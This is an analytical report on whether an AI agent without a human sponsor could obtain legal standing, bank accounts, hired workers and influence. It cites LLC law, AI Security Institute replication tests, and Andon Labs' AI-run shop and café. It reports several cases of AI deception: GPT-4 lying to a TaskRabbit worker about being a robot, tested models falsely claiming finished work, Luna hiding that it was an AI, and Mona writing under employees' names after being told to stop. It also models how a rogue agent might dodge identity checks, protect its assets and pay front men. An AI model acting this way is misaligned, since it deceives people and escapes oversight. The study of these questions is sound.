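The owner of an account or other asset has to be a legal person, meaning anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court. Humans and companies are both legal persons. The law professor Froomkin, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, calls it "convenient" to treat a corporation as a person for such purposes. AI systems do not have this status. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that robots are property in law, so nobody can sue one. According to Powell's *Autonomous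 Systems as Legal Agents*, American law also requires that when one party represents another, both are persons. A model that agrees a price by email is therefore legally closer to a communication tool than to an employee.

### Leasing a warehouse

Suppose an unsponsored agent has $200,000 in cryptocurrency and wants a five-year lease on a warehouse for goods it sells online. It can find the building, compare rents and negotiate by email, but it needs a company to be the tenant because a lease is a contract and the agent cannot enter into one itself.

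The usual American choice is a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and normally do not have to pay its debts. Stripe's *How to create an LLC* lists eleven steps, including filing the founding document with the state, appointing a registered agent to receive court papers for the company, and writing an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company. People or firms must therefore be involved before the company has any money, since someone must file the documents and someone must agree to act as registered agent.

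The company then needs a bank account. Chase, one of the largest American banks, tells new owners that they need a federal tax number to open one and to apply for licences. *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, by Meow, a company that sells banking services to businesses, lists six documents that every bank requires, starting with the letter that confirms this number. The bank also checks the identity of the people behind the company, so a human with genuine identity documents has to be involved.

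A new company has no payment history, so a careful landlord may ask for a large deposit or for a person to guarantee the rent. Someone with authority to bind the company then signs the lease. Software can apply an electronic signature, but only if a person or the operating agreement has given it that authority. If a leaking roof damages the goods, the company can sue the landlord, normally through a human lawyer.

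A company can therefore be the tenant, hold the account and bring the lawsuit, but it needs a human to pass the bank's identity check. An agent that gained control of a company could own assets through it but would still need a human for that check.

Some businesses could operate without a bank account or a company. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagines software that runs a network of vending machines. It pays people in bitcoin to install and fill the machines once it has verified their work. But without a company, the software could not sue to recover a machine that someone had taken. A business might accept that risk for one vending machine but is unlikely to accept it for a warehouse full of stock.

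### Testing models on an identity check

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It included a first measurement of how well models handle identity checks. The institute identified four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new computers, obtaining money or compute, and keeping control of the new computers. It tested these with 65 tasks in 20 families, and simulated outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

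The institute tested seven leading models. On 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine families.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7 percent chance of success on each one to reach 50 percent overall:

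1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Trial and error is riskier for an agent opening a bank account than for one installing software, because a bank may permanently reject an applicant after one or two suspicious applications.

The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing a suitable server on a cloud provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed completely at the identity check, even though the simulated check was simple. The institute concluded that models would face "significant barriers" to using the traditional financial system without human help.

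Developers had released better image generators after the tests, and the institute forecast that later models would do substantially better on the check.

The forecast matters because it treats the barrier as partly a lack of skill. A better model still has no passport, but whether it can deceive a particular check depends on both the model's ability and the quality of the check, which banks can improve. An agent that passed a check could still lose the account later.

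Later results neither confirm nor refute the forecast. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives scores for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. The report mentions that the tests cover identity checks but gives no separate score for them. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, the group of tasks that originally included the identity check, but a model could average well across that group and still fail the identity check.

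Even a model with a perfect score on the tests might not be able to replicate itself in the real world, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests examine the steps separately and in simplified form, while a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

The tests could also underestimate what models can do. In the original round, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or claimed to have finished work they had not started. But the institute published examples of models that attempted the identity check and produced crude results, so refusal cannot explain all the failures.

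### A company that nobody owns

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could control a company with no human owner. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. A human founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which a particular program determines the company's actions. The founder then transfers the program's hardware and any rights in its code to the company, and finally resigns, leaving the company with no members.

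Under this scheme, the program controls a company, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself. For most purposes, this is just as useful as being a legal person. The company could lease the warehouse, hire a lawyer and sue the landlord, with the program making the decisions.

The main legal difficulty is the last step, which leaves the LLC without members. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern noticed that this rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot override, which suggests that an agreement could override it. He concedes that the omission may be an oversight. If an agreement can override the rule, one permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance.

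Bayern also describes two ways to avoid the 90-day rule. The founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Or the company could have members who cannot interfere. He imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven refusals would block a change, and the founder could pay 20 members in advance to vote no.

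Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes this reading of company law. According to Bayern, Scherer relies mainly on definitions. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", which suggests that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also argues that, under the statutes, members or managers are meant to run the company.

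Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the same law describes circumstances in which an LLC without members survives. Virginia's law provides for a company that has no members when it begins. These are good replies to the claim that an LLC must have a member at every moment, but weaker evidence that it can go without members for ever, because such provisions have a more ordinary use. Bayern's own example is a family company waiting for the children to take over after their parents die. Both scholars were predicting what courts would do, and a court could accept a gap of that kind but still refuse to recognise a company designed never to have an owner.

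The method also starts with a founder who knowingly gives the program a company and then leaves. An agent with only internet access would have to find someone willing to do this. One founder might be enough, because the first company could form others and put other programs in charge of them. But a bank would still want to know which people were behind each new account.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it a serious danger. He argues that a program could use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it was a program. He expects such companies to do best in crime, because the programs controlling them, having no bodies, would be hard for the police to catch and impossible to punish.

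He identifies four weaknesses in company law. Programs can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Companies can move easily from one legal system to another. Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. States compete to sell registrations, so none has much reason to impose strict rules that would send customers elsewhere.

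LoPucki was too optimistic about how easily such companies would make money. He suggested that researchers might already have solved that problem, since programs could beat the best human players of chess and Go. Eight years later, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven far more capable agents a bank account, and none of them found a customer. The claim that nobody could punish such a company is also too strong, because a court can order a bank to hand over the company's money even though it cannot imprison a program.

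His point about secrecy is harder to answer, and it does not depend on companies without members. An agent could operate behind an ordinary company whose registered owner is inattentive or invented. Bayern similarly observes that operating agreements are private, so outsiders would first have to discover that software was in charge. Even a clear ruling against Bayern's method would not prevent this. The bank's identity check would then be a more important safeguard than the company register.

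### Laws against AI personhood

Several states have since passed laws on the legal status of AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the first two that deny it personhood. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also counts a 2023 North Dakota law as denying AI personhood, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

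More such measures may follow. The Regulatory Review found that at least nine state legislatures had introduced or passed them by June 2026, and Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed another in April, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending two months later.

The Idaho and Utah laws do little to block Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the company, and both laws leave corporate personhood intact. A bill before the Ohio Legislature would come closer to blocking it by barring AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company and voiding any such appointment. It would also deny them the capacity to own or control property, including financial accounts. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains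 the same prohibitions.

Such a law could invalidate an operating agreement that openly puts a program in charge. It would be less effective against an agent that gives instructions to a human manager, or one whose company was formed in a state with more permissive laws. Some states had already changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely by code (Reyes, 2021).

### Freezing and seizing what an agent has

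An agent that gets past the identity check can still lose its money afterwards. How easily depends on what it holds.

| What the agent holds | Who can block or take it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | The bank, or a court acting through it | The account |
| Stablecoins | The company that issued them | The wallet's address |
| Bitcoin in its own wallet | Anyone who obtains the secret key | Access to a computer that stores the key |
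| A lease, stock or machinery | The landlord, a creditor or the police | The building's address |

A bank can freeze an account before it investigates. The account holder can object, but an AI agent would need a person to do this on its behalf, and the bank would probably check that person's identity again. A stablecoin issuer can block tokens without knowing who holds the key to them.

Bitcoin has no issuer, but Bayern suggests that a court could order officials to access the computer running a program and seize the program's keys. That would work only if they found the computer before another copy of the program moved the coins. Investigators can also follow the coins and wait for them to reach an exchange that checks identity.

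An agent with no owner would struggle to contest the seizure of its property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that property law can assign abandoned property to someone new when nobody can trace its original owner. Self-governing AI complicates these rules, but an agent could not appear in court to argue that it had not abandoned the property. If it held the property through a company, the company could defend the case. But a company can lose automatically if it fails to respond to a lawsuit, so the agent would have to notice the court papers and hire a lawyer in time.

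Courts can also put pressure on the people around an AI agent. Bayern argues that the designer of a dangerous system could be liable for negligence, and that people who keep it running could be liable too. Forming an LLC would not excuse them from responsibility for their own wrongs. A hosting company or registered agent that learned of a lawsuit would have good reason to drop the client.

A small business can limit its losses by spending quickly. If an agent earns $1,000 a day and empties its account every week, a freeze costs it at most $7,000. A five-year lease is much more exposed, because the company has to make 60 monthly payments from accounts that a bank can close. To have an even chance of keeping one account for that long, the monthly risk *r* of losing it must satisfy

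(1 − *r*)⁶⁰ = 0.5,

which gives a risk of about 1.2 percent a month. Ten accounts would make a single freeze less damaging, but the agent would have to get through ten identity checks, and a bank that connected the accounts could close them together.

### Bank accounts for AI agents

Payment companies are making it easier for identified customers to let AI agents spend their money, even as regulators try to keep unidentified customers out. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that by May 2026, Visa, Stripe and the backers of x402, a standard for payments by software, were all pursuing this market.

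Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes an arrangement in which a person forms a company through a service such as Stripe Atlas, for $500 or more, and waits one to two weeks for its tax number before an agent opens the bank account. On 28 May 2026, Meow announced that agents could form the company too. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, promises each agent its own LLC, account and payment card from a single conversation. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, says forming a company takes fifteen minutes.

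These are the company's own claims about its product, and they describe sponsored agents. Crawford writes that the agent "walks the operator through" the process, after which the founder receives a corporate card. The agent saves the operator some paperwork, but the operator is still accountable for the business.

A project called ClawBank claims that an agent named Manfred formed its own corporation autonomously. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the developer, Justice Conder, as saying that to the company's knowledge no other AI agent had done so. Manfred's account on X listed a tax number, an insured bank account and a wallet, and said, "I do not need permission to exist." JBizNews reports that the company is registered in Ohio, where a pending bill would bar an AI system from managing it.

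Manfred had a publicly known developer, so the case doesn't show what an unsponsored agent could do. Its significance depends on whose identity the tax authority and the bank accepted. If they accepted Conder's, Manfred completed the forms for a company that a human is responsible for. In a later demonstration described by Unchained, two ClawBank agents signed a contract for a logo after Conder told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Conder chose the goal and supplied the setting, and the agents chose the deal.

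None of this lets an unsponsored agent pass the identity check, though it could help one indirectly. An agent that escaped its owner's control might already have a company, a bank account and a card, which would otherwise have been hard to get. It could use them until the owner or the bank noticed, which could take a while if the owner had dozens of agents with separate accounts and rarely looked at the statements.

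Banks will also become used to software that fills in applications and makes payments, so an agent posing as a customer's assistant will seem less strange. But a bank that knows an agent operates an account can set a low spending limit and require a person to approve anything unusual, which it wouldn't know to do if the agent pretended to be human. Standards for paying directly from a wallet would help an unsponsored agent more, because it could buy data or computing time without a bank, but a warehouse landlord would still ask who the tenant was.

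## Hiring people to act offline

Even an AI agent with a company and a bank account needs people to carry boxes, install servers and unlock doors. People who think internet access is enough mostly assume that the agent can pay for this help. Since 2023, several experiments have let AI systems recruit workers. The systems found willing people fairly easily but found it much harder to manage them. The researchers or companies running the experiments supplied most of what made the hiring possible.

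### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In the usual version, the model could not solve a captcha, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied when the worker asked if it was a robot. Boing Boing (2023) listed the steps from the model going to TaskRabbit to the worker handing over the answer. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that ran the test, gives a fuller record in *The TaskRabbit example*.

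The researchers chose the task, telling the model that it could not solve captchas and that it should hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card holding $250. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for the model and described each page to it in text.

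The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who set up the account in under twenty minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another captcha and planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which would have had the same problem. A researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, entered the worker's answer and encountered a second captcha.

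At this point the worker asked, half jokingly, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and claimed to have a vision impairment. It composed this lie itself, although the researchers had given it the false name. The worker solved the second captcha and got a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. But the captcha had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, probably because waiting for a person took so long. The researcher ended the test without the model ever getting into the account it had paid for.

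thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, complains that very few people have read about this set-up. The complaint is fair, but ARC Evals was open about its reasons. It wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models of the time, so it helped the model past obstacles that seemed trivial.

The test is decent evidence that a stranger who has begun to suspect a client will still do a small, harmless-looking job after a one-sentence explanation. It provides no evidence that the model could have obtained the TaskRabbit account or the debit card, which an agent with only internet access would have needed first. The worker also had little reason to probe further, since the $20 job didn't put them at risk.

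### A shop with two employees

Three years later, Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, let an agent called Luna hire staff for Andon Market, a shop that opened to the public in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and then let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a company post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude models and had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit.

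Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It rejected physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant said they could not see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. In other cases, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's launch post, Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them.

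Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so they accepted jobs at a company whose manager was an AI. Andon Labs had good reasons for this arrangement, but it means the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have taken the job if their wages had depended on Luna alone.

The shop has lost money. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that after about five months, the shop had taken in around $20,000 and just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Running the model cost roughly another $20,000. News Anyway gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, nearly twice what the shop took in.

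These figures suggest that the bank balance understates the loss. If the sales revenue went into the same account, about $60,000 had left it. Rent and model costs alone would account for $57,500 of that, leaving only about $2,500 for stock and two full-time wages, so Andon Labs probably paid some bills separately.

The prices may have put off some customers. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment, but that novelty brings people in only once. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a September visit by a reporter from the news site SFGate, who found no customers there.

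### Slow to fire

Luna had more trouble supervising its staff than recruiting them. When asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules, it wrote an employee handbook, under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning. It then lost track of the handbook. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee came late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna excused every instance. One Sunday, when nobody else was working, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

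Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes how the dismissal happened. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. The company then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and Luna recommended "parting ways". People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Besides being late, the employee had left the shop during working hours, taken the company card home and thrown away good stock, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, which relays a San Francisco Standard report.

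Andon Labs published its account, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", on 14 August 2026. It called the dismissal the first by an AI boss that it knew of, but cautioned that "It's a single event" (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). To check whether only one model behaved this way, the company replayed the case with seven leading models. It said on X that most would have done the same as Luna, which was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. In July, when Luna was running Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

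Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. He seems right, which suggests that Luna lacked skill, since it already had the authority to recommend a dismissal and the records to justify one. A better memory might fix much of the problem. Developers could also make an agent stricter, and etailment reports that Petersson has seen more ruthless models make more money in tests. But the person who noticed that something was wrong worked for the sponsor, and an unsponsored agent with the same weakness might have paid an unreliable worker indefinitely.

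### A café without pastries

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 on the same plan, with an agent called Mona as manager and humans as baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

Mona spent some of the money on things the café could not use. According to Andon Labs' own post, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

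The Israeli news site ynet reports that Mona spent about $38,000 in its first months and brought in $9,000 while running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company then switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered less. One employee admitted that Mona would have found it very hard to manage without someone there to fix problems, so the baristas were supplying judgment as well as physical labor.

Mona's new caution left the café short of food. Over the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food. When a visitor came in November to buy a cinnamon bun, the display was empty and the only food on sale was a chocolate ball sealed in plastic, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

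The latest report is no more encouraging. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Nine sales at $6 each would bring in $54, which would not pay one barista for a full day.

Neither business covered its costs, so neither shows that an agent can use hired labour to make money. They do show that people will take instructions from an AI manager for months when a real company pays them. The losses may have come from some combination of the agents' bad commercial decisions, the shop's high rent, and the usual difficulty of a first year, when many shops and cafés run by people also lose money. Andon Labs did not open comparable branches with human managers, so it is hard to tell how much the agents' decisions mattered.

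### Half a million people for hire

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, removes the employer from this arrangement. People offer their time on the site, and AI agents can search the listings and book somebody to collect a parcel, attend a meeting or take a photograph. The site soon claimed more than 500,000 sign-ups but had few completed jobs. A reporter for Wired magazine who offered to work there earned nothing in two days.

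The sign-ups are weak evidence that half a million people would work for an AI. Registering was free, many people probably signed up out of curiosity, and the site reported the count. But even if only one in 100 was serious, 5,000 people would be more than enough for an agent that needed a handful of helpers. The site was short of clients with money and useful work for people to do.

Some of the clients may not have been agents. A person might write a posting directly, perhaps to publicise a start-up. An agent might write one because its owner told it to hire somebody, or because it decided on its own that it needed a person's help with some broader goal. All three kinds of posting would look alike on the website, and only the last would be much evidence that agents use human labour on their own initiative. The numbers of sign-ups and jobs do not distinguish between them, so the share of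 postings from agents acting on their own is unknown and could be very small.

### Checking work from a distance

Suppose an agent pays someone $100 to install a server in a rented room. Doing the job properly costs the worker $60 worth of time and effort, so a dishonest worker would rather send a photograph of somebody else's server. Whether this pays depends on the chance *q* that the agent finds out and on what the worker would then lose:

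*q* × (payment + value of future work) > cost of doing the job.

If the agent catches half of all fakes and never intends to hire the worker again, cheating costs the worker an expected $50, which is less than the $60 it saves. If the worker also expects future jobs worth $500 to them, the expected loss rises to $300 and the worker does better by being honest. An agent can therefore get better work by offering long-term work, provided that workers believe the agent will still be there next month.

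The agent can easily check whether a server has been installed by looking for it on the network. The quality of concrete in a foundation is much harder to verify online. The agent could hire a second person to inspect the first person's work, but this costs more, and the two might collude and split the money.

Luna could see much of what its employees did. When one messaged about stepping out, Luna told the employee not to leave, and later recorded that the front-door camera showed the shop empty with the door open. Cameras did not help with lateness, because Luna recorded late arrivals but then excused them. Workers were likely to be caught but had little to lose. A stranger's rented room would probably have no camera that the agent controlled, and the worker could decide what to photograph.

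### When the worker learns who the client is

Luna's employees stayed even though they knew that their manager was an AI. This is some evidence that workers won't leave as soon as they find out, but these employees also knew that Andon Labs would pay them whatever happened. Someone working for an unsponsored agent has no such guarantee. They might ask for payment in advance, which would leave the agent with no protection if they disappeared. A freelance website can hold the money until the job is done, but it may then ask the client to identify itself.

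The risk to the agent grows when the helper holds its property. Suppose a front man owns a company on paper for an agent that pays him $5,000 a month, and neither side can go to court. Each month there is a 3 percent chance that the arrangement ends for some unrelated reason. The expected total of his future fees is

$5,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $167,000.

If a person hired to hold a company for an AI agent cares only about money and does not fear punishment, he has a reason to run off with it once it is worth more to him than keeping the job. To keep $10 million safe, the agent would have to pay one such person $300,000 a month or divide the property among 60 people at $5,000 a month each, which comes to $3.6 million a year either way. Dividing the property limits the loss from one betrayal but requires the agent to rely on 59 more people.

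Many people are more honest than the calculation assumes, and some would fear the agent or believe in its cause. The calculation also omits that Karnofsky's human allies would have a reason to stay, because they expect good treatment once AI systems are in charge. On the other hand, the police could offer a front man something the agent cannot, such as a lighter sentence. The calculation also assumes that he trusts the agent to keep paying. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance each month that it will vanish or drop him, his future fees are worth only $50,000.

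### Secrecy as the numbers grow

An agent can hide what it is only if everyone who knows stays quiet. If each of them independently has the same small chance of exposing it within a year, the chance that the secret lasts the year falls quickly as more people learn it.

| People who know | 1% chance that each exposes it | 0.1% chance that each exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
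| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The agent can limit how many people know it is an AI by telling almost nobody, as Tegmark's Prometheus does, but ordinary workers still notice odd things. The TaskRabbit worker guessed correctly that the client was a robot after two captchas. Over several years, a client who never appears in person and answers messages at all hours of the night gives people more to wonder about.

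Keeping each group of workers unaware of the others also means that only the agent can coordinate them, so the whole operation stops when the agent makes a mistake or loses its server. Andon Labs' agents relied heavily on employees who knew the business well enough to correct them.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

A person or company has to be responsible for what an agent does as an employer. The magazine Success reports that Luna set pay $2 an hour lower for female employees than for the man it hired, but it is the only source here for the claim. If this is true and the jobs were comparable, the company could face a discrimination complaint. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees checked for compliance themselves.

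A sponsored agent can also leave its sponsor responsible for conduct that the sponsor forbade. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing authorities under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, Mona wrote to them again under another employee's name.

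When an AI agent has no sponsor, liability falls on the people who act for it. Under American law, a person who signs a contract for someone they do not name, or for someone who does not legally exist, is usually bound by it personally. A manager who hired staff for an unsponsored agent could therefore owe their wages if the agent disappeared, or face a claim if one of them was injured at work. Managers who understood this risk would want high pay or a large deposit. Others might work for low pay until the first lawsuit, when they would have a strong incentive to tell the court what they knew.

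### North Korea's remote workers

Human organisations have already earned large sums through remote work under false identities. The US State Department, Treasury and FBI warned in a May 2022 advisory that North Korea had thousands of IT workers who hid their nationality to get jobs with foreign companies. Some workers earned more than $300,000 a year, and some teams more than $3 million. A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that the workers brought in $250 million to $600 million a year, which is well within the range of what a firm can earn.

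The workers needed helpers in their employers' countries. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers hold jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme took in over $17 million, or around $55,000 per company. She had helped the foreign workers appear to be in the United States, and her arrest exposed much of the operation she had supported, though the wider programme continued.

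The case of the IT workers is stronger evidence for the proponents than the AI experiments. It shows that people who never meet their employers can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year under false names, with help from a much smaller number of local people. Copies of a capable agent, which would not need food or sleep, could do the IT workers' jobs.

The agent would still lack what the North Korean state provides. The state trained the workers, controls where they may travel and can punish their families if they defect. It collects their wages and spends them through its own institutions, beyond the reach of American courts. An agent without a state sponsor would have to leave the money in wallets or with people it could not punish. The workers also did their jobs well enough to keep them, while the best agent in late 2026 still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the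 Remote Labor Index.

### Strangers manage strangers already

Proponents can fairly reply that none of these difficulties is unique to AI. Remote firms hire people whom no manager meets in person, and criminal groups use couriers and front men who know little about the people above them. If humans can run such organisations remotely, a capable AI agent should be able to learn how.

The reply shows that distance alone would not stop an agent. But ordinary remote firms work partly because each side can sue the other, and because a firm that cheats its contractors gets a bad reputation. Criminal groups cannot use the courts, so they rely on threats, family ties and long acquaintance, and they still lose people and money to informers. An agent would start without these ties, though it could build a reputation under a stable false name and might learn enough about its helpers to threaten them.

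An AI agent would have an advantage as a manager because it could assign a copy of itself to every worker and check every photograph and receipt, while a human supervisor with 50 workers has little time for each. This attention is not yet cheap. Luna's model costs came to about $4,000 a month for a shop with two employees, although that also paid for ordering, pricing and bookkeeping. Even so, 27 late arrivals passed without a warning. Lower prices and better memory would help with both problems.

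An agent could also hire established firms instead of managing individuals. A removal company supervises its own drivers, insures the load and has a reputation to protect, so the agent has much less to check. For a single delivery, the company may care only that the client has paid, but a firm contracted to build and guard a data centre will want a legally responsible client, as a landlord does.

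## Influence over people and institutions

An agent that can persuade people may not have to pay them. It might persuade someone to lend it an account, or gain things that are not openly for sale, such as votes and official permits. But "influence" can mean changing one person's mind, gaining loyal followers, or getting an institution to act, and an agent that is good at one may fail at the others.

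An AI system that persuades someone may still not get the resources it needs. A person can agree with a chatbot and forget the conversation within days. A devoted follower will remember it but may have no authority over anything the system needs. A bank clerk convinced that a customer deserves a refund may still have to reject the claim because a document is missing.

### Changing one person's mind

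*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated their agreement again after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

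The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

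The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 when it could reply in under a second with nearly 300 words. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. But the participants were giving away a small sum they had just received, and an agent that asked strangers to send their savings to its own wallet would probably do much worse.

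All the participants had volunteered for online research that paid about £12 an hour, and had given informed consent. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

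Suppose an agent wants to raise average support for a policy by one point in a population of 10 million, and everyone responds as the volunteers did. If it could hold every conversation just before a vote, it would need about 775,000 of them:

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 12.9) ≈ 775,000.

If the conversations took place several months earlier, it would need about 5.3 million of them. Copies of a model could easily hold that many conversations, but each person would have to spend 14 minutes talking. At the study's rate of pay, their time would cost about £2.2 million in the first case and £14.7 million in the second.

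### Chatbots with followers

OpenAI's model GPT-4o attracted followers who kept campaigning for it long after they had lost access to it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

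By October, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. More than 30 people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that other users threatened to cancel their subscriptions or wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. OpenAI did not reverse its decision, though some versions of the model remained available to software developers.

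In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first protest. Over a third of the users treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. Others had built their work around it. Lai found that people turned from complaining to protesting largely because OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme, and about 11 percent of them concerned petitions and other collective action.

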